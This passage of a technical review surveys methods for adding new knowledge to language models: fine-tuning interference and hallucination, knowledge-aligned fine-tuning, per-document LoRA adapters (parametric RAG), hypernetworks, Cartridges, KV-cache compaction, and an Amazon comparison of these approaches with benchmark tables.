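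Many new facts push in different directions, so their effects partly cancel, as in a random walk. The typical disturbance to an old fact is then proportional to

η √(S / d), with S = M × (average squared overlap)

where M is the number of new facts and d the length of the vectors. A hundred times as many facts produce ten times the disturbance. The model loses an old fact when the disturbance exceeds the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival, which would explain why the maybe-known facts suffered more. It also suggests why penalties on the weights did so little. They limit the size of every change equally, whether or not it overlaps with an old fact, while self-distillation limits changes to the scores.

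The formula ranks the damage correctly within each experiment, but not between experiments. With the measured similarities, a million random identifiers would have an S about 40 times that of 10,000 realistic names (0.45² × 1,000,000 compared with 0.71² × 10,000). The formula therefore predicts more damage from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of at most four points, compared with 10.3 for the names. The measured similarity probably overstates the overlap that matters, because vectors inside a language model tend to share a common direction whatever they represent. The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed and that no two new facts have the same answer, but the team's measurements show the keys moving, and the countries used as answers repeated. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the formula only to predict which facts are damaged more, not by how much.

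### Limited capacity and the habit of answering

One rival explanation is that the model runs out of capacity and new facts displace old ones. If so, a million random identifiers should do about as much damage as a million realistic names, but the identifiers did almost none. *MixSD* (2026), which proposes another form of self-distillation, attributes forgetting to training answers to which the model assigns low probability. That can't explain the difference between a realistic name like Bergadena and a random identifier either, because the answers were the same countries in both cases.

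Gekhman and colleagues suspected that training on unknown facts teaches a model the habit of answering without knowledge, which is harder to rule out. Both kinds of invented place were equally unknown to the model, so this habit should have done equal damage with each, but the damage differed. However, Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. The habit would mostly affect questions that the model could never answer, and their test includes none of these. Their result shows that the habit is not the main reason for lost facts, but it leaves open whether training on unknown facts makes a model invent more.

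Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that it does in *Stick to What You Know*. They studied knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, which limits the training answers to what the model already knows. Their method, Recall Rewrite, splits each training answer into single claims and has another model write five questions about each claim. The model to be trained answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it. The other model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

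The team trained Qwen3-4B on three versions of the same data to isolate the effect of unknown claims. Each version had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but the share of known claims in the answers differed. They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The numbers of unsupported claims in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Known claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
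|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,490 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,540 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,730 |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the one trained entirely on known claims refused often. Interference between stored facts doesn't predict this, since a model that has lost facts should, if anything, refuse more. The result fits a learned habit much better, although the answers with more known claims were also longer, which the team did not control for. Training on half unknown claims did about as much harm as training on all unknown claims, so the effect was not linear, unlike the one Gekhman and colleagues found.

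Both explanations can be right, because they concern different errors. Interference explains why a model wrongly answers questions it used to answer correctly, and the habit explains why it answers questions it should decline.

Knowledge-aligned fine-tuning also has drawbacks. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the original answers, the full Recall Rewrite method raised the share of supported claims in the biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%, but it halved their number, from 5,061 to 2,561. On a test with questions about invented concepts, the model declined 79.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 50.7%, but it also declined more answerable ones. A simpler method, which trains the model on its own unchecked answers, brought no improvement, probably because those answers also contain hallucinations. Because knowledge-aligned fine-tuning removes new facts from the training data, it can't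 inject any. Becker and colleagues recommend retrieval or further training on raw text for adding new facts.

### Similar wording and attention to names

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled what the model knew by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on rephrased biographies of 2,000 of these people and reserved half of the 2,000 for testing. They then fine-tuned it on questions about the other half. In four variants, all the questions about one attribute concerned people whose biographies had not been in the training data.

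Accuracy on the attribute that the unknown facts covered fell by about half or more. When the unknown facts were birth years, for example, accuracy on the test people's birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, while accuracy on their death years, fields and universities fell by about three points at most. A small number of unknown facts also did much more harm when the training data contained no known facts of the same kind.

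The key probably includes the wording of the question as well as the person's name. If it represented only the name, as in the simplified memory, new birth years should have disturbed the same people's death years too, although known examples in the training data partly protected the other attributes. A further experiment supports this explanation. The team trained the model on unknown facts with questions such as whether someone's birth year is odd, then tested it on variants of each question. Performance fell 16.6% on variants with nearly the same words but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, compared with only 6.7% on variants with the same meaning in different words.

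This raises doubt about whether the overlap is "semantic", as Kaplan and colleagues call it. Bergadena resembles Bergamo in both its spelling and the kind of thing it names, and replacing parts of the name changes both similarities. Operators may therefore need to worry most about new names that look like names the model already knows, such as drug names, regardless of what they refer to.

Dang and colleagues also found that the model's attention to the person's name when answering fell as the share of unknown facts grew. Keeping the attention layers' output similar during training reduced the damage to the affected attribute. This is compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that training the feed-forward networks alone causes the full loss, because those networks supply the input to later attention layers, and attention can therefore shift even if its own weights stay the same.

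The problem persisted in larger models. On the affected attribute, Qwen3-8B lost 81% of its accuracy and Qwen2.5-32B lost 74%, compared with 54% for the small model. The training settings differed, so these figures don't show a trend with size, and frontier models are larger than any of these.

The team's remedy, KnownPatch, places a small number of known facts at the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, while the same data in random order helped less. KnownPatch also helped with attributes that the added facts didn't cover. Questions about universities, for example, can't teach a model anyone's birth year, so the earlier training had evidently not erased all the birth years the model got wrong. In the terms of Calderon and colleagues, the model still stored those facts but could no longer recall them.

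## Parametric RAG: one small adapter for each document

Fine-tuning writes every new fact into the same weights, so new facts can damage old ones and are hard to remove. Parametric RAG instead trains a separate LoRA adapter for each document. The system still retrieves documents for every question, but it adds their adapters to the model instead of adding their text to the prompt. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Su, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and reported that it beat ordinary retrieval on most tests.

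### From passage to adapter

The documents were short Wikipedia passages. The model that will later answer the questions first rewrites each passage in other words, then writes three questions about it, with answers. A program joins the rewritten passage, one question and its answer into a training text, and does the same for the other two questions. It then trains a new rank-2 adapter on these texts in a single pass, while the model's own weights θ stay frozen. Training changes only the adapter, Δθ, to minimize

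−Σ_t log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}; θ + Δθ)

where the sum runs over every token of the passage, the question and the answer. The adapter modifies only the feed-forward networks.

The rewriting and the questions serve the same purpose as the paraphrases in the Microsoft study. When Su and colleagues left out both steps, scores dropped on all the tests. Leaving out the questions lowered them more than leaving out the rewriting.

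All this happens before anyone asks a question. When a question arrives, a keyword search picks the three best passages, and the program adds their adapters to each feed-forward matrix W:

W′ = W + α(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃)

Here α is a fixed scaling factor. The model then answers from the question alone, and its weights return to W before the next question. If a passage changes, the operator retrains only that passage's adapter. This method assumes that separately trained adapters work together when added, but in a comparison by Amazon, merged adapters failed on harder documents.

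### The reported gains

Su and colleagues scored answers with F1, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows the scores of Llama 3 8B, multiplied by 100.

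| Test | Text in the prompt | Adapters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.7 | 39.3 | 42.6 |
| HotpotQA | 22.8 | 35.6 | 45.6 |
| PopQA | 16.1 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 35.5 | 45.4 | 47.3 |

The results for smaller models were less consistent. With Llama 3.2 1B, adapters scored lower than text on HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions. To check whether the rewritten passages and generated questions explained the gains, the team also put them into the prompt as text. With the 8B model, this did worse than the adapters on all four tests.

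Another experiment in the paper points to a different explanation. The team first trained each adapter on 600 questions and answers from the benchmarks' training sets, instead of starting it from random numbers. This raised Llama 3 8B's score on ComplexWebQuestions from 45.4 to 55.9, a slightly larger gain than the one from replacing text with adapters. None of the 600 questions appeared in the test, so much of what the model learned from them was probably the style of answer that scores well on the benchmark. Su and colleagues also give output format as one reason for the gain.

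### Scoring answers regardless of length

F1 favors short answers. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a question about what the singer Tamar Braxton fractured in an accident. With the text in its prompt, a model answered "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth". The answer is correct, but only two of its ten words match the reference answer, "her nose", so its F1 is 0.33. With adapters, the model answered "her nose" and scored 1.

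Adapters tend to produce short answers, so Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison using a larger model to judge whether each response contained the right answer, whatever its length. The model's verdicts matched human ones in 96.7% of 300 cases. They also removed sample questions from the prompts and the training data so that the adapters could not gain by learning a benchmark's style. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its first three rows are averages over the same four benchmarks.

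| Questions and model | Unaided | Adapters | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, Llama 3.2 1B | 22.0 | 25.6 | 28.0 | 30.6 |
| Benchmarks, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.9 | 20.2 | 24.1 | 27.1 |
| Benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B | 27.9 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 34.4 |
| 2025 news, Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5 | 13.5 | 64.2 | 71.2 |
| 2025 news, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| 2025 news, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8 | 20.3 | 69.8 | 77.2 |

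On the benchmarks, adapters did worse than retrieved text with the two small models but two points better with Qwen2.5 7B. Poor retrieval probably explains part of that advantage. On ComplexWebQuestions, the retrieved text lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 33.7% to 26.0%, while the adapters raised it to 44.7%.

The benchmarks also cover Wikipedia facts that the models may already have learned. To avoid this, Tang and colleagues collected 300 news articles published after the models' training data ended and had a model write two questions about each, one of which required combining several facts. They supplied the right passages without a search, either as text or as adapters. For Qwen2.5 7B, the text added 54 points and the adapters added 4.5.

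The team did not retest Llama 3 8B, for which Su and colleagues had reported large gains. The adapters also had little training text. Su and colleagues generated about two new tokens per passage token, while EntiGraph generated 350. Generating more text might narrow the gap, but preparing each passage would then take more computation.

### Why a weak adapter can still help

Adapters add 4.5 points on their own but 7.4 points to a model that already has the text. This can happen because accuracy counts only the cases in which the right answer scores highest, so it can miss smaller increases in that answer's score. Suppose a remembered wrong answer has a score of 3 and the right answer has a score of 0. The adapter raises the right answer's score by 1 and the text raises it by 2.5, so neither is enough alone. If the effects add up, the right answer reaches 3.5 and overtakes the wrong one.

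Tang and colleagues looked for this effect inside the models. Adapters for passages from the same article were more alike than those for passages from different articles, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The adapters seem to capture a passage's topic better than its details. They also changed the model's predictions mostly in its last layers. The team concludes that the adapters steer the model toward the relevant content, while the text supplies the details.

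Some of the benefit probably comes from practice at answering questions from passages. In a further test on 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, again with the right passages supplied as text, adding the passage adapters raised accuracy by an average of 9.6 points across the three models. Tang and colleagues then gave the systems with and without passage adapters a general adapter, trained on 400 examples from the same generated material. The average lead of the system with passage adapters fell to 3.4 points, and in one of the six comparisons it was seven points behind. They attribute the gains primarily to the content of the documents, but on these averages the content accounts for only about a third of the gain.

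### Conflicting and irrelevant passages

Tang and colleagues also tested passages that contradict the model's training. They used 900 questions with passages in which key names had been replaced with plausible false ones, and counted the false answer as correct. The models gave the false answer more often with adapters alone than with no help, but less often than with text alone. Combining text and adapters had the strongest effect in all three models. An operator with trustworthy documents might therefore use adapters, like context-aware decoding, to make a model follow those documents over its training, but adapters would also make the model more likely to repeat outdated or planted claims.

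To simulate a bad search, the team replaced one or all three of the retrieved passages with random ones. Text with adapters beat text alone at every noise level. With adapters alone, accuracy never fell below the unaided model's, even when all three adapters came from random passages. Tang and colleagues infer that the model can recognize and ignore irrelevant adapters. A simpler explanation is that adapters have little effect on the answer whether or not they are relevant, since even the right ones changed few answers about the news.

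### How much one adapter can hold

The adapters lose most of a passage's details, although they have ample capacity to store them. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured the capacity of adapters by training them on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token came from a set of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits of information and the sequence carried 704. A random sequence is unpredictable, so if a program can use the trained model to compress the sequence to 100 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 604.

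LoRA adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with about 4 for full fine-tuning of the same small model. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter on the feed-forward networks stored more than four times as much as one of similar size on the attention layers, which supports Su and colleagues' decision to put their adapters on the feed-forward networks.

A parametric RAG adapter for Qwen2.5 1.5B has 1.76 million parameters, which could hold about 3.5 million bits at two bits each. A 100-word passage takes about 4,800 bits as plain text (around 600 characters), so the adapter has room for more than 700 such passages. The loss of detail therefore probably comes from the short training. Tan and colleagues trained some adapters for up to 256,000 steps, while Su and colleagues used a single pass over three short texts. Storing a text is also easier than learning to answer questions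 about it.

Since an adapter has so much spare room, an operator might prefer to put many facts into one. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*. They trained a single rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on between one and 3,000 facts that the model didn't know. The adapter learned all the facts when there were 500 and 98% of them when there were 3,000. With 3,000 facts, adding ten paraphrases of each question raised the share learned to 99%, while adding ten known facts for every new one lowered it to 48% after the same number of training passes.

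Training on new facts made the model less reliable on other questions long before the adapter reached its capacity. The team sorted 21,036 questions by how reliably the model answered them, as Gekhman and colleagues had done, and checked which ones moved up or down a category after training. After a single new fact, 5.3% of the questions moved down and 3.4% moved up. After ten new facts, 24.5% moved down and 2.1% moved up, but after 50 the figures were 14.8% and 6.0%, so the damage did not grow steadily with the number of facts. Adding known facts to the training data helped in the ten-fact case, where the share moving down fell to 15.8% and the share moving up rose to 6.8%.

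Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell as the adapter learned more facts. After training, the model also rarely declined to answer, and when the training data favored certain answers, it tended to repeat them. These results support keeping a separate adapter for each passage, because each adapter can then harm only the answers to questions for which the search returns its passage. They do not show how many facts a shared adapter can safely learn.

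### The cost of 21 million adapters

Separate adapters take up a lot of space. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with three feed-forward matrices that measure 4,096 by 14,336 or the reverse. At rank 2, the adapter for one passage contains

3 × 32 × 2 × (4,096 + 14,336) = 3,538,944 numbers

At two bytes per number, that is about 7 MB. Su and colleagues give 4.72 MB, but their formula counts only two of the three matrices. The Wikipedia collection commonly used for such tests has about 21 million passages, so a full set of adapters would need roughly 150 TB. The text takes about 13 GB, less than a ten-thousandth as much.

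Su and colleagues suggest making adapters only for popular documents, since a small share of pages attracts most of the traffic. That would save space, but it would leave rare facts, which models know least well, without adapters.

Preparing the adapters also takes computing time. By the paper's estimate, making one takes as much computation as processing its passage 12 times. If the system retrieves six passages per question, it saves enough computation to make up for this once there are twice as many questions as documents. With three passages per question, as in the experiments, it needs four times as many questions as documents, or 84 million questions for all of Wikipedia. An operator who switches to a new model has to make every adapter again.

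The time saved per question was also modest. Adapters cut the average from 3.03 to 2.34 seconds on one test, but loading and merging them added 0.32 seconds, so the net saving was 12%. Tang and colleagues expect parametric RAG to be slower than ordinary retrieval on a busy server, because current software is not built to swap adapters for every question.

### Hypernetworks that write the adapter

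A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. *Dynamic Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation for Test-time Knowledge Enhancement* (2025) uses one in a method called DyPRAG, which generates an adapter only when the search returns a passage, so the operator doesn't need to store any. The frozen model reads the passage, and the hypernetwork turns the model's vector for the last token into the adapter's matrices A and B. Developers train the hypernetwork to reproduce adapters made by the slower method of training one for each document, so they still have to make a set of those first. *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a tutorial, describes the approach as scalable and efficient.

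Tang and colleagues found no significant gain from DyPRAG. On the benchmarks, Llama 3.2 1B averaged 21.6% with DyPRAG and 22.0% on its own. On the 2025 news, it averaged 9.2% with DyPRAG and 8.5% on its own. This seems to be because the hypernetwork generated nearly the same adapter for every passage. Adapters for passages from the same article were about as similar to each other as adapters for passages from different articles.

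Even so, DyPRAG helped Qwen2.5 1.5B when the model also had the text. Accuracy on the news questions rose from 64.0% to 69.5%, almost as high as the 70.3% with individually trained adapters. An adapter that hardly varies between articles can't supply the facts of a particular one, so most of this gain must come from something general, such as training on the task. For Llama, DyPRAG added only 2 points, compared with 7 for individually trained adapters, so the content of individually trained adapters may matter more for Llama.

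The failure may occur because a single vector has to represent the whole passage. *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) at least removes that bottleneck by giving its hypernetwork a vector for every token.

A larger hypernetwork might also help. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, trained hypernetworks with between 167 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 1.25 million questions, some of which required up to four linked facts. For each question, the hypernetwork read a few facts, usually one relevant and three random, and wrote an adapter for a frozen model. The prediction error L on new questions fell smoothly with the size T of the frozen model:

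L = 72 × T^(−0.226)

By this formula, doubling the size of the frozen model lowers the error by 14.5%. Doubling the width of the hypernetwork lowered it by only about 6%, so an operator with a fixed budget would do better to choose a larger frozen model.

Dhankhar and colleagues also compared hypernetworks with ordinary LoRA training. On reworded questions from subjects left out of training, each doubling of the frozen model's size cut the error by 7.1% with a hypernetwork and 5.6% with LoRA. These rates don't show which method is more accurate at a given size. The frozen model also did better on the omitted subjects than on the others before either method was applied.

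The study has few implications for parametric RAG because it used single-sentence facts rather than retrieved passages. The paper is inconsistent about whether the hypernetwork receives the relevant fact during the test, so it is hard to tell how much the adapters had to store. The hypernetwork's size is also a problem, since one had about 2.5 billion parameters while the model it served had only 1.5 billion.

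### Shared adapters and last-layer experts

Another way to save space is to let passages share adapters. *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (Su, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains a small set of adapters on the whole collection, along with a table that gives each passage's mixture of adapters in each layer. With eight shared adapters and 32 layers, for example, a passage would need only 256 numbers of its own instead of 3.5 million. The paper reports better results than earlier forms of parametric RAG. To add a new passage, an operator can freeze the adapters and train only the passage's mixture. Most of the detail then has to come from adapters that were not trained on the passage, which may not work well for a new name or date. And because passages share adapters, training on one can change the model's output about another, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

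Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generation-Augmented Generation*, also remove the search. They train a small model on a specialist field and pass a fixed number of its internal vectors to the large model instead of text.

In *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection*, Yue, Su and colleagues (2026) keep one adapter per passage but attach it only to the last feed-forward network. For Llama 3 8B, a rank-4 adapter of this kind would take up about 0.44 MB, and a set covering all of Wikipedia would take up about 9 TB. The placement also lets the system change adapters in the middle of an answer without invalidating the KV cache. Changing an adapter in an earlier layer would alter the inputs from which later layers compute their keys and values, so the cached ones would no longer match. No keys or values are computed after the last feed-forward network, so changing an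 adapter there leaves the cache valid.

The system measures the entropy of each next-token prediction. When the entropy passes a threshold, it uses the text so far as a search query and loads the adapters of the three best passages. With Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, this method got the best or joint best result on 11 of 14 scores. On HotpotQA, 18.0% of the Llama model's answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 17.0% for ordinary retrieval and 7.3% for the older parametric method. Most of these scores are exact match or F1, so they share the bias toward short answers that Tang and colleagues criticized. The method was slower than ordinary retrieval, at 2.7 seconds per question compared with 1.9, and used nearly three times as much GPU memory.

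Entropy can also fail as a trigger. Su, Yan and colleagues had found that two older systems, which search only when the model is uncertain, rarely searched with Qwen2.5 1.5B because the model was confident whether or not it was right. Yue and colleagues still improved that model's scores on most tests, but a model that is confident in an outdated fact would never load the adapter that could correct it.

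## Amazon's comparison: the same document in the prompt, in a cache or in the weights

The gains reported for parametric RAG came from tests on short Wikipedia passages that the models had probably seen in training. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Carraz Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test at Amazon. They gave a model the same documents in six ways and asked the same questions each time.

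The main model was Qwen3-8B, and the documents came from five benchmarks. LongHealth contains the records of 20 fictional patients, with about 11,700 tokens per patient. FinQA contains 380 extracts with tables from company earnings reports, each about 1,000 tokens long, and its questions require a calculation. The other three use IBM support notes (TechQA), research papers (QASPER), and stories and articles (QuALITY).

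### The six contenders

The simplest option is to put the text in the prompt. The model then builds a full KV cache, which takes about 1.7 GB for a LongHealth record.

A Cartridge is a much shorter cache that stands in for the document. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, start with the ordinary cache of the document's first few hundred or few thousand tokens, then train those keys and values directly while the model's weights stay frozen. When they trained a Cartridge to predict the document's own text, it memorized the text almost perfectly using 107 times less memory, but the model answered other kinds of questions badly. Training on generated conversations about the document solved this. The resulting Cartridges performed as well as the full text with 38.6 times less memory on average. They also worked for a textbook of 484,000 tokens, although the model's context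 window was 128,000.

Compaction also produces a shorter cache, but it calculates the cache instead of training it.

The other three methods change the network. LoRA, here at rank 64, modifies the feed-forward matrices. An MLP adapter is a small extra network in each layer that reduces the signal from 4,096 numbers to 512, expands it again and adds the result to the original signal. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each document needs its own copy of the model.

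### How Compaction shortens a cache

Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. For every new token, a head computes a query vector q, which it compares with the stored keys k to weight the stored values v:

output = Σ_j exp(q·k_j) v_j / Σ_j exp(q·k_j)

The sum in the denominator is the attention mass, and the document's share of it determines how much the document counts relative to the rest of the prompt.

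Suppose four document tokens have the same key and each contributes an attention mass of 1, while the rest of the prompt contributes 4. The document then gets half of the attention. Deleting three of the four tokens to save space would reduce its share to one fifth. Compaction keeps the share at half by giving the remaining key a weight of 4. It also replaces that key's value with the average of the original four, so the output stays the same.

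Real keys differ, so the match is only approximate. In *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026) record the queries the model produces as it repeats the document. They choose which keys to keep, often those that received the most attention. For the recorded queries, they then find the weights that best reproduce the original mass and the values that best reproduce the original outputs. Both are least-squares problems, which a computer can solve in seconds. Shrinking the cache degrades some heads much more than others, so the method gives those heads more of the space.

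### Imitating a model that can see the document

Cartridges and the three weight-based methods used the same training data. GPT-OSS 120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, read part of a document and wrote 20 questions at a time. Qwen3-8B answered each question with the text in its context, and a program recorded the probabilities that Qwen3-8B gave to possible next tokens. This produced about 40,000 examples per benchmark.

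Training then adjusted the cache or the weights to minimize

Σ_t KL( P(· | document, x_<t) ‖ P_adapted(· | x_<t) )

where x_<t is the question and the answer up to token t. The teacher on the left is the original model with the document in its prompt. The student on the right has only the question and whatever the cache or the weights have learned. Kaplan and colleagues used a similar penalty to protect old facts, but here the teacher supplies the new ones.

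The student learns more from the full set of probabilities than from the chosen token alone. If the teacher assigns a probability of 70% to a dose of 40 mg and 25% to 20 mg, the student learns both probabilities. With LoRA, training on the full set gave an average score of 64.6, compared with 60.9 for ordinary next-token training. But the student also learns the teacher's errors, so if Qwen3-8B misreads a table with the document in the prompt, the student may misread it too.

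### One document at a time

In the first test, the model always received the right document. The caches were half the length of the full cache, except the Cartridges for research papers, which were a third as long. Scores are percentages, but the benchmarks use different measures. FinQA scores are the share of answers with the right number, QASPER uses F1, and another model grades the TechQA answers.

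| Method | LongHealth | QuALITY | QASPER | FinQA | TechQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 37.5 | 43.6 | 19.2 | 2.9 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| Text in the prompt | 87.4 | 82.5 | 56.7 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 73.6 |
| Compaction | 87.7 | 82.1 | 54.8 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| Cartridges | 81.1 | 78.6 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 75.8 | 70.6 |
| LoRA | 75.3 | 73.7 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 74.3 | 64.5 |
| MLP adapters | 74.8 | 72.3 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 72.5 | 62.2 |
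| Full fine-tuning | 69.0 | 72.8 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 76.0 | 59.8 |

The low scores without a document show that the model had not already learned most of these facts. All the methods did about equally well on TechQA, where the answer is usually a passage in the support note. They differed most on FinQA, where one wrong figure makes the answer wrong. Full fine-tuning did worst on average even though it can change the most parameters. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues link this to damaged general skills, because full fine-tuning scored lowest on tests that require a strict answer format.

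On FinQA, LoRA scored 14 points lower than Cartridges. A rank-64 adapter for this model takes up about 226 MB and the average FinQA Cartridge about 77 MB, so the gap wasn't due to a lack of space. Eyuboglu and colleagues, at Stanford and other universities, had also found Cartridges more accurate than LoRA adapters of the same size.

Unequal training may explain some of the difference. The Cartridge scores are identical to those in *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026), an earlier paper by three of the comparison paper's four authors. Training in that earlier paper ran for 80 passes through the data, while the comparison paper reports only 5 to 20. If the weight-based methods got the shorter training, the Cartridges had an advantage. It was probably modest, because *Cartridges at Scale* also reports that 10 to 20 passes are often enough to reach 95% of a Cartridge's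 best score.

### Stronger compression changes the order

Compaction is the most accurate substitute for the text when the cache stays fairly long, but it loses accuracy quickly as the cache shrinks. On LongHealth, its score fell from 87.7 at half the original length to 46.5 at a hundredth. The score for Cartridges fell only from 81.1 to 77.3, still above LoRA's score. Training a Cartridge can combine information from many tokens in one position, whereas Compaction has to build its cache around keys already in the document.

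FinQA is an exception to Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues' description of Cartridges as nearly unaffected by compression. In the figures from Hardalov and colleagues, the Cartridges' score on FinQA fell from 62.7 to 45.0 at a twentieth of the document's length and to 23.0 at a hundredth. Compaction did worse, scoring 19.3 at a twentieth. A hundredth of a FinQA document is about 17 cache positions, which have to hold every figure in the tables.

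Zweiger and colleagues reported better results for their own method, Compaction. In their test with the smaller Qwen3-4B, it did better than Cartridges on QuALITY at a fiftieth of the length, and Cartridges did better only on LongHealth at a hundredth of the length. The two teams may have used different versions of Compaction, which range from very fast to more accurate. Zweiger and colleagues also acknowledge that more training might have improved their Cartridges.

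The ranking also depends on the model. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated the single-document test on Gemma-3-12B. Text in the prompt averaged 68.9, Compaction 65.2 and LoRA 50.8, but Cartridges averaged only 37.3. They attribute the low score to damage to the model's general skills. Gemma 3's design may also contribute, though the team didn't test this. Five of every six layers attend only to nearby tokens, so they may be unable to attend to much of a long Cartridge. Cartridges therefore can't be recommended for a new model without testing them on it first.

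### Several documents at once

The team then tested Qwen3-8B with a search that retrieved one to ten passages. The system identified the document each passage came from and loaded the cache or LoRA adapter prepared for that document. It joined caches end to end and averaged the weights of adapters.

| Method and benchmark | One passage | Several passages |
|---|---|---|
| Cartridges, TechQA | 70.7 | 70.9 (ten) |
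| Compaction, TechQA | 65.4 | 26.4 (ten) |
| LoRA, TechQA | 57.4 | 23.5 (three) |
| Cartridges, QuALITY | 72.5 | 74.6 (ten) |
| LoRA, QuALITY | 70.8 | 44.2 (ten) |
| Cartridges, LongHealth | 70.8 | 83.2 (ten) |
| Compaction, LongHealth | 72.9 | 56.3 (ten) |

Retrieving more passages makes the search more likely to include the right document. On LongHealth, the right record came first for about 76% of the questions and was among the candidates from ten passages for about 96%. But only Cartridges and ordinary text benefited from more passages. With three passages, the merged LoRA adapters lost nearly everything they had learned. LoRA scored 23.5 on TechQA, compared with 21.1 for no document, and its FinQA score fell from 34.5 to 4.9, compared with 2.9 for no document.

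Training a single LoRA adapter on all the documents worked better than merging. This adapter scored 40.0 on TechQA and 13.0 on FinQA, still far below Cartridges, and it must be retrained whenever a document changes.

Text still did better where exact figures or wording mattered. In tests by Hardalov and colleagues, retrieved text scored 73.2 on TechQA, compared with 71.0 for Cartridges, and it also scored higher on FinQA. On LongHealth, Cartridges at a twentieth of the length matched retrieved text's best score of 75.4 with about a quarter of the tokens.

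### Why averaging fails and joining can work

Averaging three adapters changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃) / 3

If only the first document is relevant, its adapter has a third of its normal effect, and the other two shift the signal in directions unrelated to the question. The model can't separate the matrices once they are added together, and scaling up the sum would strengthen the wrong documents along with the right one. The team tried three other ways of merging five LoRA adapters, including one that adds the products and one that first removes conflicting changes. All four methods scored within about a point of each other on every benchmark.

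Joined caches stay separate, and the output for any query is a mixture of what each would produce alone, weighted by its share of the total attention mass. If the right cache has a mass of 90 and two wrong ones have 5 each, the right one supplies 90% of the output. If all three have a mass of 30, the result is as diluted as with averaging. Joining therefore works only if the wrong caches have little mass for that question.

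A cache trained alone may not work when loaded with others. It is trained only on questions about its own document, so it can attract every query without increasing the training loss. Hardalov and colleagues trained a Cartridge for each LongHealth patient in this way. The model scored 73.6% with only the right Cartridge loaded, but 26.0% with all 20 loaded, which is below the 37.5% it scored with no document and close to the 20% expected from guessing.

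They fixed this by changing the training. In three out of four examples, the student still had only the right cache. In the rest, the program also loaded a random selection of other documents' caches, while the teacher still saw only the right text. To match the teacher, the student had to get its answer from the right cache, so training reduced the attention it gave to the wrong ones. The score with all 20 caches loaded rose to 77.8%. It reached only 56.4% when training used at most ten extra caches, so the model needs to be trained with about as many caches as will be loaded in use.

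Eyuboglu and colleagues had claimed that separately trained Cartridges work together without any such change. They tested this on pairs of company filings and measured how well the model predicted reference answers. Pairs of Cartridges did better than a single Cartridge or a prompt with part of the text cut off. Both results can be right, because two caches for different companies interfere much less than 20 caches for similar patients.

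The new training also makes the multi-document comparison less fair to the other methods, because the Cartridges had been trained to ignore irrelevant documents and the LoRA adapters and compacted caches had not. Without that training, the Cartridges' performance also collapsed. Training LoRA adapters together might teach each one to have little effect on questions about other documents, but the team didn't try this. So the results show that averaging separately trained adapters fails on these documents, without ruling out other ways of combining knowledge stored in weights.

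### Damage to general skills

To measure catastrophic forgetting, the team tested the adapted models on school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), instruction following (IFEval) and general knowledge (MMLU). None of these tests concerned the injected documents.

When the model was Qwen3-8B, Compaction and LoRA caused essentially no loss at any size. Cartridges lowered scores by 6% on average, mostly in programming, where the loss reached 16 points at strong compression. MLP adapters were harmless up to a width of 384, but at the largest size the mathematics score fell from about 92 to about 60. Full fine-tuning also caused severe losses.

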